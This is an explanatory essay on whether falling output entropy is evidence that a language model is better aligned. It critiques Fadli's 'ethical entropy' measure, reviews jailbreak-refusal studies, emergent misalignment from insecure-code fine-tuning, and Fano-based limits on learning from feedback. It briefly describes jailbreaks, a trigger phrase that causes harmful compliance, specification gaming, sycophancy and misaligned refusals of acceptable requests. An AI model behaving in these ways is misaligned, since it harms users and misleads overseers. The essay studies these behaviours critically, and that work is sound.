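# Is lower output uncertainty evidence that a model is better aligned?

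## Output uncertainty, alignment and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting which word fragment comes next. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. Researchers describe how widely those responses vary using measures from information theory, mainly entropy. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some papers treat a fall in a model's uncertainty as a sign that the model has become better aligned. For example, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) sorts responses into five categories of conduct, computes the entropy over those categories and takes a low value as a mark of alignment. Whether that inference is sound depends on which kind of uncertainty fell and how often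 the same fall occurs in models that nobody would call aligned.

### From a prompt to a response

A language model adds one token (a word fragment) to the text, then uses the extended text to predict the next (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The output distribution is the set of these products for every response the model could give. It is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token responses. Researchers therefore sample from it by running the same prompt many times and counting the responses.

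The temperature setting controls how often the draws depart from the most likely token. The network gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the split becomes 94% to 6% at T = 0.5 and 67% to 33% at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always takes the top token. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so a drop in uncertainty can come from a software setting alone, and a comparison between two models means little unless both ran at the same temperature. Many programs also lower entropy by discarding the least likely tokens before each draw, as *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) did in its measurements.

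### Post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the typical components. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply good responses to sample prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce those responses.

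Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy.

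Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. In the basic setup described in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the model writes out a complete chain of reasoning, and a rule-based program assigns a yes-or-no reward based on the final answer. Türkoğlu cites the large gains of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.

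All of these methods shift probability from some responses to others, which usually narrows the distribution. Yang and colleagues found two to five times fewer plausible next tokens in post-trained models than in their base models. But alignment training does not guarantee that a model is aligned. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, added unsupported information 21% of the time on tasks with a supplied text, compared with 41% for its predecessor GPT-3. However, it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it produced less toxic language than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer.

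### Entropy, and what it is the entropy of

Entropy is average surprise. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, which comes to one bit for a probability of a half and two bits for a quarter. If a model gives three responses with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, the entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and log₂ n bits when n outcomes are equally likely. Papers that use natural logarithms report entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

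Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution, not how close the decision was. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to distributions with one clear favourite and a long flat tail. If one token has 70% of the probability and a thousand others share the remaining 30% equally, the entropy is about 3.9 bits, even though no other token comes near the favourite. An even split between two tokens is a much closer decision, but its entropy is only one bit.

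The sum also depends on the list of outcomes, which differs from paper to paper. Token entropy covers the possible next tokens and is usually averaged across all positions in a response. Answer entropy covers the distinct meanings of whole answers, and behaviour entropy covers categories of conduct such as "appropriate refusal".

Entropy over a model's text, answers and behaviour can change in different directions, as an invented example shows. Two models answer the question "What is the capital of France?" Model A gives one of four equally likely sentences, all of which name Paris. Model B gives one of two equally likely sentences, one naming Paris and the other Madrid. Text entropy is two bits for A and one bit for B. Answer entropy is zero for A and one bit for B. Behaviour entropy, with "answers" and "refuses" as the categories, is zero for both. Replacing A with B would therefore lower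 text entropy, raise answer entropy and leave behaviour entropy unchanged. Average token entropy would also fall if all the sentences had the same number of tokens, because token entropies along a response add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole text.

Concern about this mismatch led to answer entropy. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several responses, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. With five samples, the result cannot exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out. The grouping step is a weak point because the reported entropy depends partly on the tool that does the grouping. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested the off-the-shelf tools usually used for this step. One common type gave an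 average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length. Another gave 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact.

In real models, too, uncertainty can fall by one measure and rise by another. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, drew 32 responses to each question in several mathematics benchmarks from models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For a model called ProRL, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, but average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. The final answers became more concentrated while the steps towards them became less predictable. They also compared two models that share a starting point, Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B. Skywork had lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50), so which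 model counts as more certain depends on the measure. Something similar happens in programming tasks. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that, compared with base models, preference-tuned models had less variety in vocabulary and syntax but more variety of meaning among usable outputs. A claim that a model's entropy fell is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which entropy was measured.

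### Better aligned with what?

The word "alignment" has many definitions, and not all of them are compatible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) settles on a working version, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", on the ground that scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Behaviour is what they can observe. A claim about alignment then has two blanks to fill, which 

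*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) poses two questions: what object ought to be aligned, and what properties must it have? Here the object is a model's output distribution, the properties come from a stated target, and "better aligned" means closer to that target.

Targets can be broad or narrow. OpenAI's Model Spec is a broad one, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is also broad and sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. A narrow target might be to refuse every request on a fixed list. A target can also be a mix of responses, such as heads and tails in equal shares for a simulated coin.

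The alignment target has to be specified before output uncertainty can count as evidence of alignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that unless the relevant intention is fixed independently of the outcome, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann doubts that human values supply a unique and stable target, but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that asking whether a system is aligned means asking for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Two people with different standards can correctly reach different verdicts on the same outputs.

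Alignment is a relation between a model's output distribution and a target, while entropy depends only on the distribution. People who use the same probabilities and the same list of outcomes will get the same entropy if they calculate it correctly, and they don't need to know the target to do so. Any link between entropy and alignment must therefore come from how models and targets happen to be related, which has to be established by evidence.

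### Evidence as a ratio

An observation supports one hypothesis over a rival when it is more probable under the first than under the second. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. If the ratio is one, the observation favors neither hypothesis. Classical statisticians, among others, oppose the law, and some of its supporters would report only the ratio. Bayesians multiply the ratio by the prior odds, the odds before the observation, to get the new odds.

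In an invented example, 90% of aligned models have low entropy, and so do 85% of misaligned models that have been through post-training. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If a model starts with even odds of being aligned, observing low entropy raises the probability from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.85), or about 51%. Low entropy is almost worthless as evidence here, even though nearly all aligned models have it. Raising the probability to 90% would take 39 independent observations of this strength, and repeated measurements of the same model's entropy are not independent.

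The strength of this evidence depends heavily on which alternative is considered. If the alternative were a base model, and only 10% of base models had low entropy, the likelihood ratio would be nine and observing low entropy would raise the probability that the model meets the target to 90%. But most people can already tell an assistant from a base model, so the useful comparison is between post-trained models that meet the target and those that do not.

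That second group is a mixture, which is where I think the real disagreement lies

Some misaligned models behave erratically, and others behave badly in a steady way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of the erratic ones and 95% of the steady ones have low entropy. If the two kinds are equally common, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. If nine in ten misaligned models are steady, it drops to 1.03.

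The main question is how much more probable a given fall in uncertainty is if a model has moved closer to its target than if it has not, and for which tasks and kinds of entropy the ratio of those two probabilities is well above one.

### The case for yes

A model that always refuses a request has a behaviour entropy of zero on that request. When the target is to refuse every time, any entropy above zero is therefore decisive evidence that the model falls short. Even occasional lapses add up over repeated attempts. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 5% of runs, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

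*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports results consistent with this. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, a behaviour entropy of 1.46 bits out of a maximum of 1.58. Within every model, prompts that drew more compliance had less stable labels, with rank correlations between compliance and stability ranging from −0.47 to −0.70.

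Part of that correlation arises because these models refused in roughly 79% to 93% of responses. A model that complied with a prompt had usually refused it in other responses, which lowered agreement. The pattern also does not carry over from prompts to models. Gemma 3 12B had the most stable labels of the four but the lowest refusal rate, 78.5%, while Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and was among the least stable. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but in this group stability would have been a poor way to choose the safest model.

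## Entropy measures how settled a model is, not what it has settled on

When the target is to refuse every time, a model that wavers falls short of it. The direct argument for low entropy runs in the opposite direction, from steadiness to good behaviour:

- Misaligned models behave in a disordered way.
- Entropy measures disorder.
- Training lowers entropy.
- Therefore, training makes models better aligned.

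The conclusion follows only if misaligned models are always, or nearly always, disordered. Even if disorder is a sign of misalignment, an ordered model could still be misaligned, just as a person with a normal temperature can still be ill.

The argument also works only if "disorder" keeps the same meaning throughout. Entropy measures disorder in the sense of how widely probability is spread across possible outcomes. If misaligned models are "disordered" only in the sense that they depart from what people wanted, the argument joins two unrelated claims. The least controversial premise is that training lowers entropy, but it does so whether the reward is good or bad.

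### Ethical entropy

Samih Fadli develops the argument in two papers. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, sets out the theory. By analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, it holds that a model's "ethical entropy" rises unless developers keep doing "alignment work" to counteract the drift. The measurement paper, in which Fadli sorts responses into categories of conduct, tries to observe this in real systems. The five categories are:

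- helpful and aligned: accurate, safe help that fits what the user wants
- helpful and misaligned: an attempt to help that disregards the user's values or constraints
- aligned refusal: turning down a harmful request
- misaligned refusal: turning down an acceptable request
- off-topic or irrelevant.

If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of responses in each category, ethical entropy is

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄ + p₅ ln p₅).

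With five categories, the maximum is ln 5, or 1.609 nats.

Fadli sorted the responses with T5-base, a small language model he or she trained on 1,500 responses that people had labelled, 300 per category. It reached 94.2% accuracy on a validation set. The prompts were 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Fadli drew 100 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and compared a less-aligned and a more-aligned model from each of four families: Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Average final entropy was 0.70 nats for the less-aligned models and 0.12 nats for the more-aligned ones, a reduction of 83%. Fadli suggests that regulators could set a maximum entropy of 0.2 nats.

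Only part of this compares base models with assistants. Anthropic and Google do not offer the base versions of Claude and Gemini to the public, so Fadli used Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro as stand-ins and compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both stand-ins were already post-trained assistants, yet their reported drift of 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step is almost the same as that of Llama's true base model. If a lack of alignment training caused the drift, the stand-ins should have drifted less.

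To study drift, Fadli simulated 1,000 steps of interaction and assumed that entropy in the less-aligned models grows at a constant rate. At 0.013 nats per step, it would grow by 13 nats over the run, eight times the maximum that five categories allow. In a separate case study of a conversational system, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per step. Fadli calculates the "alignment work" in the tuned models by subtracting the tuned model's drift, which is close to zero, from the drift of its less-aligned counterpart, so it is not an independent measurement.

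Classifier errors matter most when entropy is low. A model that always gave aligned help would have an entropy of zero, but the classifier mislabels 2.1% of such responses as misaligned help. If those errors fell at random, the measured entropy would be about 0.10 nats, close to the 0.12 reported for the tuned models. However, Fadli reports that adding 10% random noise to the labels changed the estimates by less than 0.02 nats. That seems implausible for a model that always gives the same kind of response, because redrawing a tenth of its labels at random from the five categories would raise its entropy from zero to 0.39 nats.

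Better data would fix all of these problems, but it would not fix the formula.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose a model gives aligned help in 96% of its responses to a prompt and misaligned help in the other 4%. Its entropy is −(0.96 ln 0.96 + 0.04 ln 0.04), or about 0.17 nats. If 96% of the responses were misaligned instead, the entropy would be the same, because the sum would have the same two terms.

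Assigning the same shares to different categories never changes the entropy, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares. There are 20 ways to assign a 96% share and a 4% share to Fadli's five categories, and all 20 have the same entropy. In 12 of them, the dominant behaviour is misaligned help, misaligned refusal or an irrelevant answer. No entropy threshold can separate those 12 from the other eight.

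The 0.2-nat cap therefore gives some odd verdicts:

| Responses to one prompt | Failure rate | Entropy (nats) | Under the 0.2 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned help | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| Always misaligned help | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| 96% aligned help, 4% misaligned help | 4% | 0.17 | Yes |
| 96% misaligned help, 4% aligned help | 96% | 0.17 | Yes |
| Half aligned help, half aligned refusal | 0% | 0.693 | No |

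The even mix in the last row could come from a borderline request that a reasonable person might answer or refuse. It would also arise from pooling responses to different prompts. A perfect model would answer Fadli's 50 TruthfulQA questions and refuse the 50 AdvBench requests, so its pooled entropy would be 0.693 nats, almost the same as the 0.70 reported for the less-aligned models. Fadli avoids this by calculating entropy separately for each prompt, but anyone who adopts the cap would have to do the same.

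They would also have to use the same categories. When Fadli used three categories instead of five, the entropies fell by 0.15 to 0.22 nats. That change alone could bring a model at 0.3 nats under the cap.

In the theory paper, Fadli acknowledges that zero entropy represents "perfect alignment if that goal is the intended one", but neither the proposed cap nor the alarm program in the measurement paper includes that condition. The program starts from an entropy of zero and sends an alert whenever the value changes by more than 0.001 nats from one prompt to the next. A model that gave misaligned help every time would stay at zero and never trigger an alert. One different response in a batch of 50 would raise the entropy to 0.098 nats and trigger an alert, even if it was the only good response.

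The entropy formula could be changed to take account of which outcomes are bad. Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov (2017), in *Weighted entropy*, describe ordinary entropy as "context-free" because it depends only on probabilities. They study a version that multiplies each term by a weight for the value of that outcome. In their motivating example, you hear news of a storm far away and of a tree falling on cars near your parking space. The two events may be equally improbable, but the tree matters more to you.

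The weights do not fix ethical entropy. A certain outcome still scores zero, whatever its weight, because ln 1 is zero. The weighted score can even rank models the wrong way round. Suppose misaligned help has a weight of ten and aligned help a weight of one. A model that misbehaves 4% of the time then scores 1.33, while one that misbehaves 96% of the time scores 0.52. Before weighting, the rarer outcome contributes the larger term to the sum, so a heavy weight on bad behaviour can penalise a model more when that behaviour is rare than when it is common.

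### Does misalignment show as disorder?

The symmetry of the formula would matter less in practice if misaligned models were nearly always erratic. Fadli argues for something like this on the grounds that, among the billions of possible settings of a network's weights, far more produce misaligned behaviour than aligned behaviour. In Fadli's view, a training process with random noise will therefore tend to drift towards misalignment.

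Even if that is right, it concerns which model training will produce, not how varied that model's behaviour will be. Suppose 1,000 training runs each produce a model that has settled on a different wrong behaviour. The uncertainty about what a randomly chosen model will do is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but each model's own entropy is zero.

Fadli also counts specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its reward, as a source of entropy. But if a loophole reliably earns reward, training should push the model to use it every time, which would lower its entropy.

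The theory paper tests these ideas by simulating its equation, in which entropy changes at a rate equal to entropy production minus alignment work. The simulated model starts at 0.32 nats, which Fadli equates with a 90% probability on the intended goal. A model with 10% on the intended goal and 90% on one other goal would also start at 0.32 nats. With enough alignment work the entropy falls to 0.00, which Fadli describes as near-perfect alignment, but it is impossible to tell from the simulated entropy which goal remained.

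Measurements on real models give the premise some support. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared a base coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the assistant made from it and a misaligned version of that assistant. Earlier researchers had made the misaligned version by training the assistant further on code with security holes, after which it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Giordani ran all three models on the same 400 texts from each of nine datasets and averaged the entropy of their next-token predictions.

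The misaligned model's entropy fell between the assistant's and the base model's on all nine datasets. On TruthfulQA, average entropy was 1.14 for the assistant, 1.40 for the misaligned model and 2.19 for the base model. Across the datasets, the misaligned model's entropy was 6% to 30% higher than the assistant's and 7% to 36% lower than the base model's. Someone comparing it only with the assistant would conclude that misalignment raises entropy, while someone comparing it only with the base model would see a large fall in entropy and conclude, by the direct argument, that training had improved the model's alignment. These results are token entropies measured on supplied texts, for models from a single family, so they do not show how consistently the misaligned model would misbehave in its own responses.

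Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer stronger support in *Safety Instincts*. They tested four assistants with 1,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. In all four, average token entropy was lower in safe refusals than in harmful responses. The averages were 0.48 and 1.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.65 and 1.02 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The two groups still overlap a good deal. Shen and colleagues report differences of 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen harmful response would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen refusal 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

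Their explanation for the gap also implies that it may not appear in every model. During safety training, a model repeatedly practises refusing harmful requests, so its probability becomes concentrated on a few stock refusals. A jailbreak pushes it towards text it has practised much less. On this account, a model has low entropy on whatever it has practised, so a model drilled in stock phrases of compliance would have low entropy when it complied.

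Shen and colleagues then rewarded low entropy directly, using 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset and no labels for good or bad responses. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate at resisting jailbreaks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. When they rewarded high entropy, it fell to 72.1%. But the method starts from a model that already refuses most harmful requests, and the choice of prompts makes its most confident responses mainly refusals. In a similar run on Qwen2.5-7B, longer training made the model refuse some harmless questions as well. Those would be misaligned refusals under Fadli's categories, and they too would have low entropy if the model gave them consistently.

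### When entropy follows the failure rate

A defender of ethical entropy can reply that people who use it already know something about how the model behaves. Commercial assistants, for example, refuse most AdvBench requests. If the usual behaviour is known to be good, entropy comes from the exceptions, and lower entropy means fewer failures.

Under the right conditions this is correct. Suppose that all the good responses to a prompt fall in one category and all the failures in another. If q is the failure rate, the entropy is

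−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

This entropy rises from zero at q = 0 to 0.693 nats at q = ½, then falls back to zero at q = 1. A failure rate of 1% gives 0.056 nats, 5% gives 0.199 and 20% gives 0.500. Below one half, higher entropy always means a higher failure rate, so the 0.2-nat cap limits the failure rate to about 5%. Above one half, entropy falls as the failure rate rises, so a model that fails more often gets a better score.

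The requirement that failures fall in one category matters too. A model that fails 4% of the time has an entropy of 0.17 nats if every failure is misaligned help. If its failures are divided evenly among misaligned help, misaligned refusals and irrelevant answers, the entropy is 0.21 nats, which exceeds the cap even though the model fails just as often.

For low entropy to indicate alignment, good behaviour has to be the most common response to each prompt, not just overall. Two models could each fail in 5% of their responses to 100 harmful requests. One complies with every request 5% of the time, for an average entropy of 0.199 nats. The other always complies with five of the requests and always refuses the remaining 95, for an average entropy of zero. An attacker would find the second model more useful, because anyone who discovers one of the five requests can rely on it.

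In Larsen's tests of real models, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same label every time, so their behaviour entropy was zero. It would have been zero whether a model always refused those prompts or always complied with them.

To know that all the conditions hold, someone must have labelled the responses and decided which labels count as failures. At that point, calculating the failure rate takes only one more addition. Fadli's procedure counts the responses in each category before it calculates the entropy, and it returns both, but the published comparison of models gives only the entropies. The share of responses in each category would have shown directly whether the tuned models had settled on good behaviour, as they probably had.

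A failure rate is also easier to interpret than entropy. An entropy of 0.199 nats across two categories means a failure rate of either 5% or 95%. If a model produces no failures in 100 independent responses, a standard calculation puts its true failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. An estimated entropy of zero doesn't come with a similar upper bound, even though a 3% failure rate would mean a true entropy of 0.13 nats, which is higher than the tuned models' average.

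The advantage of Fadli's method comes from sampling each prompt many times. Larsen found that a single response per prompt gave the same verdict as repeated sampling only 92.5% of the time. Agreement fell from 98.7% at a temperature of zero to 90.3% at a temperature of one. A failure rate calculated from the same repeated samples would have the same advantage.

Entropy can be useful before anyone has decided which responses are good. If a target allows only one kind of response to a prompt and the model splits 70/30 between two kinds, it fails at least 30% of the time. A reviewer with thousands of prompts could use entropy to find the ones that get mixed responses and review those first, but would need another way to find prompts on which the model is always wrong.

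Deciding which responses are good can be difficult. In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Kim (2026) estimated how often models facing moral dilemmas, such as whether to protect someone's privacy when disclosure might prevent harm, stopped engaging coherently with the conflict, for example by retreating into generic safety language. This "collapse" became more likely as token entropy rose. But three trained raters who judged 1,500 of the responses agreed only about 57% of the time. Their kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect, was 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.87 for Fadli's five categories. The raters had no shared standard for "worse", so the rise in collapse is weak evidence that the higher-entropy responses were worse, and it gives the direct argument little support.

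## Conditional entropy: uncertainty about the output and uncertainty about the goal

Raters may disagree about which response is worse because nobody has settled what the model was supposed to do. Researchers can measure this uncertainty about the goal with conditional entropy. They also use conditional entropy to measure uncertainty about a model's output, so it is easy to mistake a fall in one kind of uncertainty for a fall in the other.

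The conditional entropy of A given B, written H(A | B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains once someone knows B. It equals the average of A's entropy for each value of B, weighted by the probability of that value (Bun, 2019, *Information Theory*).

The figures in this example come from a lecture handout, *Computation of the conditional entropy*. Suppose 7/8 of a chatbot's users want a short answer and 1/8 want a long one, so the entropy of the wanted length is 0.544 bits. Three-quarters of messages are casual, and their senders always want a short answer, which leaves no uncertainty. The other quarter are technical, and half of their senders want a long answer, which leaves one bit. The conditional entropy of the wanted length, given the message type, is ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.25 bits.

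### One notation for two uncertainties

Work on alignment uses conditional entropy for at least two things:

- H(goal | feedback) is the uncertainty about the intended behaviour that remains after someone has seen the ratings, comments or rules.
- H(output | prompt) is the uncertainty about what the model will produce in response to a given prompt.

Output uncertainty depends on the model's weights and sampling settings, while uncertainty about the goal depends on how closely people's feedback reflects what they want. The narrowing Yang and colleagues found in post-trained models was a fall in output uncertainty.

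Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the output are written in the same notation, so an argument can confuse them. Good feedback may lower conditional entropy about the goal, and training on feedback may have lowered the conditional entropy of a model's output, but it doesn't follow that the model has learned what people want.

Suppose a user has one of eight equally likely intentions and answers one yes-or-no question, which rules out four of them. Uncertainty about the goal falls from three bits to two, whatever the model does next. Here is how four models might respond:

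| What the model does | Goal uncertainty after feedback | Output entropy after feedback | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first of the four remaining options | 2 bits | 0 bits | 75% |
| Picks at random from the four remaining options | 2 bits | 2 bits | 75% |
| Ignores the answer and always picks option 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 87.5% |
| Ignores the answer and picks at random from all eight | 2 bits | 3 bits | 87.5% |

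Training that turned the second model into either the first or the third would remove all its output entropy. Turning it into the first would not make it right more often, and turning it into the third would make it worse.

Training can create a link between output uncertainty and correctness. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tests for this link in models that reason step by step. At each step, it compares the entropy of the model's prediction of the final answer with the surprisal (negative log probability) of the correct answer. On three sets of mathematics and science questions, the correlation was generally weak or negative in base models, higher in instruction-tuned models and highest in models optimised for reasoning. A controlled experiment found that supervised fine-tuning could produce the link. Falling entropy can therefore indicate progress towards a correct answer,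 but only if the model's training has linked the two.

### Fano's inequality

Uncertainty about the goal does limit how well any model can do. Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) survey in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, turns that uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If there are M equally likely intentions,

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M,

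where I is the number of bits that the feedback reveals about the intention. This is the fall from H(goal) to H(goal | feedback), also called mutual information. With eight intentions and one bit of feedback, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/3, or one third.

We start by guessing the intention. Finding out whether the guess is right removes at most one bit of the remaining uncertainty. If it is wrong, identifying the intention among the other M − 1 possibilities removes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. A guess that is nearly always right therefore leaves little uncertainty, so when a lot remains, the guess must often be wrong.

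The simple formula slightly understates the learner's minimum error rate, which the exact version puts at about 37% for the same example. An adviser who names the right intention 63% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other seven at random, conveys one bit and allows the learner to reach that minimum. A single yes-or-no answer also conveys at most one bit, but the error rate is then at least 75%, so actual error can be well above the minimum given by Fano's inequality.

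More feedback about the same intention lowers the limit on the error rate. For eight intentions and n yes-or-no answers, Scarlett and Cevher's formula gives a limit of 1 − (n + 1)/3. This reaches zero at two answers, although the actual error rate is then still at least 50%. Identifying the intention with certainty takes three well-chosen questions.

The inequality also shows that low output entropy can be a bad sign. A model's output can't provide more bits of information about a user's intention than the output's entropy. If a model serves users with all eight intentions and its output entropy across those users is one bit, it must fail at least a third of the time. A perfect model would have three bits of output entropy across all users and none once the user's intention was fixed.

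### The Alignment Bottleneck

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies this reasoning to human feedback. In Cao's model, people compress what they want into a judgment, then express the judgment as a rating or some other signal. Either step can lose information, so the feedback carries no more information than the more limited step can transmit. Cao calls this limit the capacity, C.

Cao assumes that there are M possible targets, each with its own correct action. The correct action has a loss of at most ε, and any action that fails to match the target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. With C in bits, Fano's inequality then gives

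average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. If right actions cost nothing and wrong ones cost one, eight targets and one bit of capacity give the same minimum of one third.

The limit is much lower when a wrong answer can be nearly right. Suppose the task is to rank five items, and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. There are 120 possible rankings, but the smallest mistake gives a loss of only 0.1. With one bit of capacity, the minimum loss is about 0.07.

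Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the loss below this limit. That conclusion depends on a set-up in which each decision has a newly drawn target, the learner gets one feedback signal about it, and the context does not reveal which of the M targets applies. The learner can use earlier labels to work out how to interpret the signal, but those labels contain no information about the new target.

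The result changes if the target stays the same. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also uses Fano's inequality, but its learner tries to identify one fixed parameter from many human comparisons. Each label can add information, so the minimum error rate can fall as labels accumulate. This setup seems a better match for a standing rule, such as a ban on helping with a particular crime. Cao's version fits cases where each user wants something different and the prompt doesn't say what.

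Cao pairs the lower limit with an upper limit from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

average loss ≤ training loss + √((KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of training examples. KL is the KL divergence, in nats, between the distribution over model settings chosen before seeing the data and the one produced by training. It measures how far the data moved the model. With 10,000 examples, a KL divergence of 200 nats and δ = 0.05, the loss on new data is at most 0.10 above the training loss.

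Cao connects this to capacity by showing that the expected KL divergence is at most m × C (with C now in nats) plus terms that cover what the context reveals about the target, what the model learns about its particular dataset beyond the targets, and how well the starting distribution was chosen.

This step makes the upper limit much weaker. If the KL divergence is as large as m × C, the m cancels, and the limit stays at least √(C/2) above the training loss however many labels there are. One bit of capacity is 0.69 nats, which gives a gap of 0.59. Feedback that fully identified one of eight intentions would have a capacity of 2.08 nats and a gap of 1.02, which makes the limit useless because the loss cannot exceed one. Better feedback therefore improves the lower limit but worsens this version of the upper one. The actual KL divergence may be far smaller than m × C, so calculating it directly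 can still give a useful upper limit.

The two limits also apply to the same loss only under further conditions. As Cao acknowledges, the training data must come from the same mixture of targets used in the lower limit, and the link between the loss developers can observe and the true loss must be known. Cao mainly uses the expected true loss given the feedback as the observed loss. To calculate that, developers would need to know how likely each target is given the feedback, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

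Neither limit includes the entropy of the model's outputs, so this theory gives no reason to treat a fall in output entropy as progress. Cao argues that once a model has absorbed the useful signal, further training fits quirks of the feedback, which could help explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If so, a model's output entropy could keep falling while the model became more sycophantic.

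### Conditioning lowers entropy on average

Some arguments rest on the theorem that H(A | B) is never greater than H(A), which sounds as though more information must always help. In Bun's proof, the joint uncertainty about A and B equals H(B) + H(A | B) and is never more than H(B) + H(A). Subtracting H(B) from both sums gives the result.

The theorem applies to the average over values of B, so a particular value can still make A less certain. In the chatbot example, a technical message raised the uncertainty about the desired length from 0.544 bits to 1 bit.

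It also holds for any B, including irrelevant or harmful information. If B is an unrelated coin toss, the entropy of A stays the same. Suppose a chatbot refuses dangerous requests unless they contain a certain jailbreak phrase, in which case it always complies. If half the requests contain the phrase, the entropy of the chatbot's behaviour is one bit. Given whether the phrase is present, the entropy is zero, even though the phrase causes the harmful behaviour.

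The theorem doesn't necessarily apply when a developer adds text to a prompt. It compares two quantities from a single joint distribution, in which the overall distribution of A is the average of its distributions for each value of B. A model's response to a short prompt doesn't have to be an average of its responses to longer ones. For example, a model asked to name a colour might choose blue 95% of the time and red 5%, an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the prompt also asks for a surprise, the model might choose evenly among eight colours, which raises the entropy to three bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the extra words produced a new distribution. A developer who adds a rule or an explanation to a prompt therefore has to measure its effect on entropy.

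### Disagreement among judges

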